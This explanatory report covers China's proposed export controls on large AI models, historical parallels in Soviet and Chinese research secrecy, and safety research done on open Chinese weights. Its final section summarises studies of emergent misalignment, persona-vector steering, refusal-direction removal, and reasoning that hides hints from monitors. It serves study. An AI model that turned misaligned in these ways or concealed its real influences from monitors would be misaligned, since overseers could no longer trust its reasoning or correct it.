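If the bank connects through the company's API, the company needs no export licence for the model. The bank sends questions and receives answers, and the weights stay where they are.

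The bank may instead want to run the model on its own servers, perhaps because it cannot send customers' records to a Chinese company. The company would have to hand over the weights, which the ministry counts as export. It would normally need an ordinary licence for this, which officials could refuse. If the company ran the model for the bank from its own cloud outside China, it could get an automatic licence. The spokesperson called the risk of this arrangement relatively controllable, presumably because the company keeps the weights.

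The company could also file for an automatic licence and post the weights on Hugging Face. The controls would not apply to the model once it was public, so the bank could download and install it without a licence. The company would face closer scrutiny for giving the model to one bank than for giving it to everybody, including the bank's competitors and potential attackers.

That makes little sense if the rule is meant to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but more if it is meant to stop companies from privately transferring valuable technology to a foreign partner without discouraging open source. The rule may also give companies a new reason to publish, since one open release would spare them from applying for a licence for each installation abroad. They would still need licences for any restricted technology they kept out of the public version, such as improvements made for a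 particular customer.

Finally, the company might publish a paper about the model. The controls do not cover a paper that only explains technology that is already public. If a paper reveals a restricted technology for the first time, it is less clear whether the exemption applies, because it covers technology already in the public domain, and this technology enters the public domain only when the paper appears. The spokesperson did not mention papers among the cases for automatic licences, although that list was open-ended.

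Officials could decide that publishing a paper makes the technology public and so needs no permission, or they could treat the paper like an open-source release and require a filing. On the strictest reading of the rules, a researcher who reveals restricted technology to foreign readers needs an ordinary licence. Many papers may not disclose restricted technology at all. If the entry for large models covers only weights and source code, as Saillofest describes it, a paper that gives only equations and training settings discloses neither.

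Timing matters most when authors send unpublished work abroad. Nature's reviewers, for example, saw DeepSeek's manuscript before publication. R1's weights were already public, but a company that submitted a paper on an unreleased model would be giving foreign editors information not yet in the public domain. It could reduce the risk by posting the paper online first, though it would still have to decide whether posting it needed permission.

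### Registration since 16 October

The licences depend on the final catalogue, but registration began on the day of the announcement and lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company has to enter the export on the commerce ministry's online platform. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. 商务部 lists four cases:

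- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that puts a foreign party in ownership or control of the technology
- anything else for which the ministry specifically requires registration

The third case resembles Meta's purchase of Manus. The second probably covers open weights, because a licence such as MIT's permits people everywhere to use the model. A paper fits none of the first three cases, so authors may not have to register a paper unless the ministry tells them to.

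To register, the company enters its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the export. These details suit a sale to a foreign partner better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination and usually no price. The ministries do not describe an approval step in the announcement. The spokesperson said registration would help officials gauge demand for such exports and guard against possible risks.

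Companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to register. If Saillofest is right that the ministries have not yet set the threshold for large models, a developer cannot be certain whether its model is on the list. A cautious company would probably register anyway, so officials would learn about more models than the final rule covers.

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), their registrations covered releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. This shows that the procedure works for open releases, but these two registrations may have been easier than later ones will be, because the ministry had consulted major companies beforehand and the news may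 have been meant to calm foreign users.

The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence that developers can still publish large models. Moonshot launched the model a week after registration began and posted the weights about two weeks later. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is above the size threshold that Bloomberg reported, so K3.1 Pro probably is too. It is not clear whether Moonshot registered the release, but the new requirement caused no obvious delay.

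The consultation closed on 15 November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights the next day, but it had also kept Qwen3.7 closed long before the ministries published their proposal, so the timing is weak evidence that the new rules influenced the decision. Other releases continued into early December, including DeepSeek's code for Huawei chips and a smaller Qwen4 model. Officials who wanted a reason to intervene could cite MiniMax's plan to open M4, a very large model.

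### Routine paperwork or a gate?

The ministry presents the revision as routine. Its spokesperson said the two ministries have adjusted the catalogue many times since 2001, adding and removing technologies, and that the new entries do not target any country. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said the United States, the European Union and Japan also control technology exports. Cui added that the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work.

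The proposal's text partly supports this view. In July officials reportedly discussed limits on both open and closed models, but their October proposal left online access unrestricted and offered automatic licences for open releases. If they had wanted to end open releases of strong models, they could have proposed ordinary licences for them.

In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a warning that Beijing can cut off the supply of models, though it isn't doing so now. Officials could move open releases from automatic to ordinary licences without a new law, and the fourth registration case already lets the ministry add situations by notice. There is a precedent from August 2020, when the same two ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list while the American government was pressing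 ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. The change gave Beijing a say in the sale.

The two readings are compatible, since a routine filing system can become a barrier when officials stop approving the filings. As Webster argued, Beijing already had legal and informal ways to stop a release, so it did not need the new catalogue for that. But filing would tell officials about a release before it happened, and they may not have known about DeepSeek V4 in advance. Under the proposed rules, officials could no longer say they had not known about a restricted model. They might still not know what it could do, because an automatic licence does not require anyone to examine the model.

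## Have other controlling states let their scientists publish?

States other than China have censored their newspapers while letting their scientists publish. Soviet mathematicians and physicists published a great deal, even under Stalin. The United Arab Emirates and Russia, where criticising the rulers is dangerous, have both produced open-weight models. In most of these cases, officials became less tolerant once a finding embarrassed them or had military value, a pattern that AI fits only in part.

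### Clearing a paper in the Soviet Union

The Soviet censorship office, Glavlit, had to examine everything before publication, down to maps and drawings. The underground bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events quotes Glavlit's regulations in *The history of Soviet censorship* (1970) and notes that they exempted research published by the Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body. The early secrecy law was also fairly loose. *Academic Science and Secrecy in the Late Stalin Period* (Bukharin and Karpyuk, 2020) explains that under a 1926 list, a discovery became a state secret only if one of two high state bodies declared it one.

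On 8 June 1947 the government reversed that default. Research in every field, even classical philology and Buddhism, now counted as secret until the author had finished it and received permission to publish. A month later the Politburo stopped the foreign-language editions of three scientific journals, arguing that they gave foreign intelligence services a full account of Soviet achievements.

By the 1970s clearance was routine. Parrott (1981) describes the steps in *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering*, relying largely on George Vladutz, who knew the Soviet information system at first hand. The director of the author's institute appointed three scientists or engineers to sign a certificate that the paper was safe to publish. If they were unsure, they consulted the institute's First Department, a secret police office that held the censorship rules. A censor at the journal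 then approved each issue before it went to press.

Vladutz estimated that approval usually took a week or two. Soviet biology journals took an average of 12.4 months to publish an article in 1965, compared with 6.9 months for Western ones, but Parrott blames this mainly on a shortage of journals. Political control slowed science more clearly by restricting photocopiers. Buyers needed authorisation from the Ministry of Internal Affairs, because the machines could copy banned pamphlets as well as physics papers. *The Materiality of Secrets*, a history of everyday Soviet secrecy, similarly finds that officials kept secrets largely by controlling objects and the spaces they occupied.

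Clearance also outlasted the Soviet Union. *Anatomy of a Public Campaign* (Levin, 2017) reports that a 1985 regulation required unclassified papers to appear in Soviet journals before their authors could seek clearance to publish abroad. The Moscow Times (October 2015) reported that Russian institutes were reviving the expert commissions. A professor named Shuper said the commissions followed instructions so secret that members could not take them out of the office. People had stopped following the old procedure, but nobody had repealed it. China's proposed filing system for AI exports could also fall out of use and later be revived.

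### Vavilov's letters to Stalin

In 1948 the physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote to Stalin asking him to relax the secrecy rules. Vavilov's brother Nikolai, a prominent biologist, had died in prison five years earlier. Vavilov used the example of cosmic rays, fast particles from space that physicists used to discover new kinds of matter. Soviet researchers had published 18 reports on them in 1946 and 1947, but about 20 more were waiting because nobody knew whether they counted as secret.

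Vavilov argued that the Soviet Union gained little from secrecy. Researchers in several countries used the same methods and often made the same discovery a few months apart, so delaying a paper mostly meant that Soviet scientists lost the credit. Secrecy also kept other physicists from finding mistakes. Liang Wenfeng similarly said in 2024 that secrecy could not protect DeepSeek's methods for long.

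But Vavilov asked for much less freedom than DeepSeek has. He would still have banned papers that had a military use, were important to industry, or reached important conclusions for medicine or agriculture. The industry rule would probably have kept a method for running language models more cheaply secret. When the first letter apparently had no effect, he drafted another that proposed a committee of leading experts to approve papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays.

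Bukharin and Karpyuk find that the Academy gained some control over secrecy decisions in practice. By 1951 prosecutors and censors were leaving these decisions to the Academy's own experts, probably because they did not want to be responsible for mistakes. The Academy's humanities institutes could also decide which works needed a secrecy check.

### Why mathematics flourished and genetics did not

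Mathematicians were affected least. Bukharin and Karpyuk followed one of the Academy's mathematics journals through the late Stalin years and found that its authors carried on almost as before. In 1950 an editorial praised the fight against "servility" to foreign bourgeois science, but the articles kept citing foreign mathematicians until about mid-1952. The journal also lost its foreign-language abstracts, which made it harder for foreigners to use.

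When censors did interfere with mathematics, they were concerned more with the author than with the content. Around the end of 1948, Glavlit rejected a Chinese mathematician's paper on linear differential operators because the censors did not know the author's politics.

Historians often suggest that Soviet mathematics attracted talented students because it was relatively free of ideology. Gerovitch calls this a possible explanation in *Informal Social Institutions in Soviet Mathematics*, but *Parallel Worlds* (Gerovitch 2013) puts more weight on what mathematicians did for themselves. They faced heavy secrecy rules and limits on foreign travel, foreign literature and university jobs, so they organised study circles, correspondence courses, specialised schools and open seminars. On this account, the state left mathematicians enough room to work around its restrictions, but did not necessarily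 treat them well.

Genetics was treated very differently. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected it as false science, won Stalin's support and drove geneticists out of their posts. Marxist philosophers had attacked physics in the 1930s too, claiming that they and the party could decide what was true. In The New York Review of Books in 1995, Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who helped start the British bomb project, attributed the difference to brave physicists and the absence of "ambitious charlatans" like Lysenko among them.

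The atomic bomb is another common explanation for why physics survived. When philosophers attacked physics again after the war, officials stopped them because they needed the physicists for weapons. Jewish physicists working on the bomb also escaped the antisemitic campaign of Stalin's last years. But the bomb project did not exist in the 1930s, so Peierls's explanation is still needed for that decade. Usefulness also did not always protect a science. Genetics was useful to a country short of food, but Lysenko promised quicker results and told Stalin what he wanted to hear.

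Being useful to the military protected Soviet physicists' jobs, but they could no longer publish. Yulii Khariton ran the Soviet equivalent of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1946. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says he believes Khariton's role stayed secret until the 1980s.

Early computing is probably the closest Soviet parallel to AI. Soviet critics called cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, a bourgeois pseudoscience, while the armed forces wanted computers. Gerovitch describes in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* how both pressures shaped the field and how some people tried to separate computers from ideology. Chinese developers have had an easier time, because the Communist Party made AI a national priority years before DeepSeek existed.

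### What Flyorov learned from missing papers

For a short time before the Soviet Union entered the Second World War, its scientists published more openly about uranium than Western scientists did. Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich published papers between 1939 and 1941 on how a nuclear chain reaction might develop. According to Dyakov's *ФТИ и первые шаги к атомной бомбе* (2013), a history from the Ioffe Institute in St Petersburg, open publications on uranium disappeared from the middle of 1940, as Western physicists stopped publishing. Soviet scientists could still publish because their leaders had paid little attention to the idea of a bomb, not because those leaders were more liberal than Western ones.

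Khariton and Zeldovich also used an open Western paper. Holloway explains that the paper, by Peierls, gave a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it. The two Soviet physicists used the method to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. They sent an article with a correct estimate to a journal in 1941, but it did not appear until 1983.

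Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, was serving in the air force by 1942. He looked for new work on fission in American journals and found none. Fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so he did not believe that its leading researchers had all lost interest. He concluded, correctly, that they were working in secret on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet programme.

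It is unclear how much the letter mattered. In October 1941 a spy had already sent Moscow a British report that judged a bomb feasible, though Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trick. Information about German research also reached Stalin. Dyakov writes that the fate of Flyorov's original letters is unknown, but that one reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science. Stalin signed the order to begin research on 28 September 1942. Peierls doubted that anyone could tell whether the letter alone would have been enough.

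Flyorov's reasoning still applies to fields where researchers normally publish. If several Chinese laboratories stopped writing about the same training method at the same time, outsiders might suspect a breakthrough or an order from the state. They could infer much less if only one company stopped, because it might have commercial reasons.

### The coronavirus genome

On 11 January 2020, Chinese time, a team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the first genome of the new coronavirus, which other laboratories needed to design tests and vaccines. The Australian researcher Edward Holmes put it online for the team. *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (Holmes, 2020) reproduces the release notice, which lists the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention among the team's partners, so this was not simply outsiders defying the state.

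The next day, officials ordered Zhang's laboratory in Shanghai to close for "rectification". South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* reported that officials gave no reason and that the closure was hampering the laboratory's research. According to The Hindu, the laboratory sent four requests to reopen and received no reply. It was not clear whether officials closed the laboratory for sharing the genome, but the timing makes that the most likely explanation.

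Zhang's later treatment suggests the same, though not conclusively. Associated Press (2024) described a series of demotions and other setbacks after Zhang published without state approval. In April 2024 the Shanghai centre evicted Zhang's team, and Zhang slept outside the laboratory in protest. The centre said it was renovating the building for safety reasons and had offered the team other space, which Zhang denied. Think Global Health notes that Zhang's collaboration agreement with the centre had expired. After the protest attracted wide attention, the authorities apparently backed down and Zhang regained access, according to Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab*.

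The genome was not a military secret, and Chinese authorities released their own sequences within days. Zhang had released it before they were ready, while they were playing down the outbreak. Punishing him could make other scientists more careful, even though it could not remove the genome from foreign computers.

Officials soon controlled research on the virus more formally. In April 2020 CNN reported on notices that two Chinese universities had posted and later removed. Under these rules, university committees could approve most papers on Covid-19, but a paper on the virus's origin also had to pass through the education ministry to a central government task force before it could go to a journal. The extra review applied to research that could suggest China was to blame for the pandemic, rather than to research that could reflect well on China, such as a paper on treating patients.

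### Closing the databases

Many of the Chinese sources that foreigners use are routine documents such as dissertations and statistical yearbooks. In March 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, told foreign universities that it would suspend their access to dissertations, conference papers, yearbooks and census data from 1 April. Journal articles remained available. CNKI cited China's new rules on sending data abroad.

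The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies had alarmed officials by using open Chinese sources to examine sensitive subjects, including technology with military uses. If so, the main danger was what foreigners could learn by combining thousands of ordinary documents. An official judging one thesis at a time would miss it, which may be why CNKI withdrew whole categories of material.

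DeepSeek's papers are much easier for foreigners to find and more useful to a rival laboratory than most of these dissertations. But they describe how to build a product, and reveal little about the army, local government or the economy. China restricted the databases the same year it exempted AI development from its chatbot rules, so it was not making all research more secret or all of it more open.

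### State laboratories in the Emirates and Russia

The United Arab Emirates and Russia also limit political speech, and laboratories in both have released language models. The table shows their main open releases up to the end of 2025.

| Developer | Owner | Open releases | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon models, from 2023 | Large sample of its web text released |
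| Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | State-funded university | K2-65B (2024) and K2 Think (2025) | Released for K2-65B; for K2 Think, only the data added in its own training |
| Sber | Russian state, by a narrow majority | Several GigaChat models, including one of about 700 billion parameters | Not released |
| Yandex | Private Russian investors since 2024 | YaLM (2022) and a small YandexGPT 5 model (2025) | Described |

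The Emirati laboratories have disclosed more about their data than the leading Chinese companies have. When the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon in 2023, it also published about 600 billion tokens of the filtered web text it had prepared for training. The university helped lead LLM360, a project that released K2-65B with its training data, code and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Outsiders could therefore study how the model changed during training, which they cannot do with DeepSeek-V4.

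The Emirati university released K2 Think's weights, its code and the data used to improve the model's reasoning. But it built K2 Think on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which had never released the original training data. The university therefore could not disclose everything about K2 Think, although it wanted to.

The Emirates give up little by publishing. Neither laboratory depends on selling access to its models, and neither has made the strongest model in the world. Publishing brings the country prestige, gives foreign researchers a reason to move there and helps it present itself as more than an oil exporter. The country also needs American permission to buy advanced chips, and open research may reassure American officials about how it uses them, though this motive is only a guess.

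Russia's government has a simpler motive. It wants models that work well in Russian and do not depend on foreign suppliers, which sanctions could cut off. Sber, the state-controlled bank, released a very large model under the MIT licence in November 2025. Yandex openly released only the small version of YandexGPT 5 and kept the stronger one closed. In both countries, state ownership went together with more openness, perhaps because owners who want prestige or independence care less about sales. These releases do not show what either government would do if one of its laboratories built the best model in the world.

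### Does autocracy hold back innovation?

An old argument holds that autocracy hinders science, because researchers need to criticise accepted ideas and people who fear punishment may avoid doing so. Yanyan Gao and colleagues tested part of this in 2017 with data on 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. They compared countries that became democratic with those that did not, and found no direct positive effect of democracy on the number, quality or originality of patents. But much scientific work doesn't lead to patents, and an autocracy can produce many patents while suppressing whole fields.

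In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked whether Chinese repression might even help one branch of AI, facial recognition. They combined news-based records of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents with nearly three million government procurement contracts. After unrest in an area, local police and other agencies bought more facial recognition technology and more cameras.

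The economists used the weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest, because weather affects how likely protests are and officials do not control it. In places that had bought more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of cities, which may differ in many other ways.

The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after winning one, they produced about 50% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers. They were also more likely to start exporting. One likely reason, which Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman examined in a related study, is that police contracts gave companies access to large amounts of government video they could use to train other products.

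This shows that a government can repress its people and still encourage innovation, at least when it wants to buy the result. Language models are harder for an autocrat to manage, because the same product that helps an office worker can also write a speech against the party. The study also counted new software rather than published research, and a company that sells surveillance tools to the police may have good reasons to innovate a lot without publishing anything.

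### Where AI fits

Embarrassment explains the controls on research into coronavirus origins, and military value explains the secrecy around Soviet nuclear physics. Soviet demographers also worked under censors who hid evidence of worsening health and falling birth rates. These motives explain the suppression of genetics less well, although geneticists were contradicting an agricultural policy that Stalin had backed. They explain the 1947 secrecy law least well, since nobody had a military reason to restrict studies of Buddhism. A frightened or overconfident government can restrict far more research than its interests require.

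A paper on GRPO or latent attention, like a Soviet paper on mathematics, contains little for a political censor to object to. A better test of the Chinese state's tolerance would be a DeepSeek paper measuring how the company's own models avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Foreign researchers publish such studies, but a Chinese developer would risk much more by doing so.

The weights fit the pattern less well. Officials tolerate them even though anyone can retrain a Chinese model to criticise the party, probably because of the surveillance that Webster describes. A model's military uses are also harder to separate from its civilian ones. Vavilov could argue that most cosmic-ray papers had nothing to do with bombs, and he proposed banning only the dangerous subject and leaving the rest of the field open. Officials cannot simply do the same with models, because a model's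 skill at hacking is partly its skill at programming.

Military value could also end this tolerance quickly. Soviet physicists were still publishing on chain reactions in 1941, but by 1948 the president of the Academy was asking Stalin for permission to print papers on cosmic rays.

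## What has safety research gained from the releases?

Researchers who study a closed model can usually do little more than send it text and read its replies. If they have the weights, they can also examine the calculations behind a reply, alter the model, and rerun the original version years later.

CSET reviewed more than 250 publications that needed access to model weights and over 130 that used closed models, and sorted the research uses of language models into eight kinds. Five are possible only with weights. Retraining a model and examining its internals also mostly require weights, because companies offer only limited forms of both through their APIs. The eighth use, prompting, was almost the only one in the closed-model papers.

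An API that returns only text does not let researchers read or change a model's activations, which are the most important internal evidence for safety. Activations are the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes each token. Researchers compare these lists across different texts to find a pattern that occurs with a behaviour such as flattery or refusing a request. They can then add or remove the pattern while the model writes to test whether it causes the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

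Researchers can also use the weights to create a fault on purpose. They fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it misbehaves, then study how the fault arose and what removes it. They call the altered model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use.

Finally, a downloaded copy of a model does not change. A company can update or withdraw a model behind an API at any time. If a team repeats a study after an update and gets a different result, it cannot tell whether the first study was wrong or the model was different.

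### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained security holes, without any comment about them. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including misogynistic remarks and talk of destroying humanity, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

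The original rates of misaligned answers were about 20 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*). The discovery did not depend on Chinese weights, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o through its API. But most outside researchers who wanted to explain the effect had to examine a model's internals, and many chose Qwen.

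Drake and Eberstadt studied Qwen2.5-32B and smaller models of the same family. They measured the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, which is a direction in activation space. When they added this direction to another model that shared only initial training with the first, 2.83 percent of its answers became misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. The effect is small, but it is evidence that the direction helps cause misaligned answers. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 percent.

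The training method also mattered. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, produced misalignment in 3.4 percent of answers after training on insecure code. Retraining all the weights on the same examples produced it in 0.3 percent. Drake and Eberstadt also tried an obvious remedy, steering a model away from the harmful direction while it trained on bad medical advice, but this raised its rate of misaligned answers from about 24 to 50 percent.

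Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of a model responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of the small Qwen2.5-3B, each on a different kind of harmful advice, and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

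| Harmful advice used in training | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The final test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the chosen heads and the random ones is large for finance and sports.

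Whether the three copies share a general mechanism for misbehaving is less clear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect depends on the training examples. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful examples in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Closer questions later drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the examples but not their content, for instance from advice to code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Haseeb and Tahir's datasets all consisted of advice, so the heads they found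 may partly reflect that format.

Some early findings about repairing misaligned models also proved fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately misaligned and realigned Qwen2.5-14B using harmful and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, which then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again. A company relying on the first result might have thought a quick repair was permanent.

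### Persona vectors

Researchers working with Anthropic developed persona vectors on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. To find one, researchers ask a model the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it, and average the activations for each set of answers. The vector is the difference:

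$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations at one layer strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also measure how far a model drifts along *v* during training, or use *v* to pick out training examples likely to cause problems.

In preventative steering, developers add the vector for a bad trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. Its creators recommended the method because models trained this way kept their scores on a general knowledge test.

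*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this steering also left refusals of harmful requests unchanged, using the two original models and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination (making things up) cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, although the model still hallucinated in more than three-quarters of cases. Much of this drop may only have reversed damage from fine-tuning on the hallucination examples, which had made the models much more willing to help with harmful requests.

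Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. On the larger Qwen, one safety benchmark improved while another worsened from 42 to 59 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes could be due to chance. The large changes still show that a developer who tests only a model's general knowledge can miss a big shift in safety.

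Persona vectors also appear in models from other developers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows them through the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, made by the American non-profit Ai2, which publishes its training data and intermediate copies of the model. The vectors for some traits, including "evil", were usable after 0.22 percent of the training, and these early vectors could still steer the finished model. The Swiss model Apertus showed similar results.

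### Does R1's written reasoning reveal what influenced it?

If the reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers accurately reflects how it reaches its answer, people can read it to catch the model cheating or planning something harmful. Anthropic's researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent.

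*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influences on their answers significantly more often than ordinary models do. Young also cites a study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A monitor that relied on R1's reasoning would catch some kinds of influence and miss others almost completely.

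Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The models mentioned the hints in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers, so a monitor needs to see the reasoning.

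Even the lowest of these rates is slightly better than the 39 percent R1 scored in Anthropic's test. Young had previously found that three ways of classifying the same answers gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, which could account for some or all of the difference. The model may also have changed, since Young reached it through OpenRouter's API. Anyone with enough hardware can settle the question by running the original R1 weights with both methods, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

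Apart from this, the experiments needed only a model that shows its reasoning, not access to its weights. Young describes all 12 models as open-weight but lists the size of Seed-1.6-Flash as undisclosed, which would be odd if anyone could download the model and measure it.

### Auditing the state's influence

Outsiders can also use Chinese models to study Chinese censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community on identical political requests, changing only whether the setting was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China, a difference that simple caution about politics would not produce.

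In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether a request helped people organise and whether it supported the government. Chinese models were more likely to refuse to help people organise, even for a peaceful pro-government event. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

But the models were less selective than those censors, and also refused some criticism unrelated to organising. In Chinese they tended to change the subject instead of refusing, so counting only refusals would miss part of the control. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

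This is good evidence about what the models do, but weaker evidence about why. Chinese and American models differ in training data and design as well as in the laws their developers follow. Liu and colleagues also could not distinguish restrictions in the weights from filters on a company's servers, although they found the China gap in open-weight models too.

Researchers with the weights could investigate this directly. Earlier work cited by Haseeb and Tahir identified a direction in models' activations that influences refusal. A researcher could remove that direction from a Chinese model and ask it about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. If the model then answered accurately, later training had probably suppressed information it had learned earlier. If it still repeated the official version, its initial training text would be a more likely source.

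### How often do researchers use Chinese models?

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched about 21 million scientific articles for research that used a language model rather than merely mentioned one. The count includes all such research, not only work on safety.

The last column of the table gives a rough comparison within safety, covering eight experimental papers from 2026. Four are on emergent misalignment (Drake and Eberstadt; Haseeb and Tahir; Li and colleagues; Rao and colleagues), and two are on persona vectors (Tang and colleagues; Moskvoretskii and colleagues). The other two are Young's study of written reasoning and *When Safety Speaks a Language*, which examines how safety behaviour inside a model depends on the language of the request.

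| Model family | Papers using one family, Jan–June 2026 | Papers using several families, Jan–June 2026 | Eight safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% | 1 |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% | 2 |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% | 2 |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% | 1 |
| OLMo | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | 3 |

Qwen leads in every column, not counting models that only graded other models' answers. But the eight papers are not a random sample. Half of them study emergent misalignment, where Qwen was the standard open model from the start.

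Qwen's lead is recent. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) still found that Llama was the most frequently used type of model. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Llama appeared in half of the papers, although about a quarter of those only discussed it. According to Dunivin, among papers that use several model families, Llama's share fell from 58.7 percent in 2024 to 41.3 percent in 2026.

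Chinese researchers account for much of the change. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. Researchers elsewhere have adopted Qwen too, but less than the totals suggest.

### Would other open models have served as well?

Other models would probably have worked for most of these experiments. Li and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in Google's Gemma 3 and in OLMo as well as in Qwen, and the persona vector method worked on Llama from the beginning. Another model is sometimes more convenient. *When Safety Speaks a Language* had to train 60 interpretability tools, one for each layer of its Llama and Qwen models, while Google had already published a full set for Gemma.

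Because Qwen comes in many sizes, researchers can test an idea with little compute on a model with 3 billion parameters, then repeat the test at 7, 14 and 32 billion. Many experiments, however, start from a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* reports that Alibaba did not publish the base versions of its 32-billion-parameter and largest Qwen3 models.

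Strong open-weight models are harder to replace than weaker ones. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* found that only three of eight large developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had released the weights of frontier models. It classed Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss as weaker than the frontier. Researchers who wanted to examine a powerful reasoning model in early 2025 had few alternatives to DeepSeek's R1.

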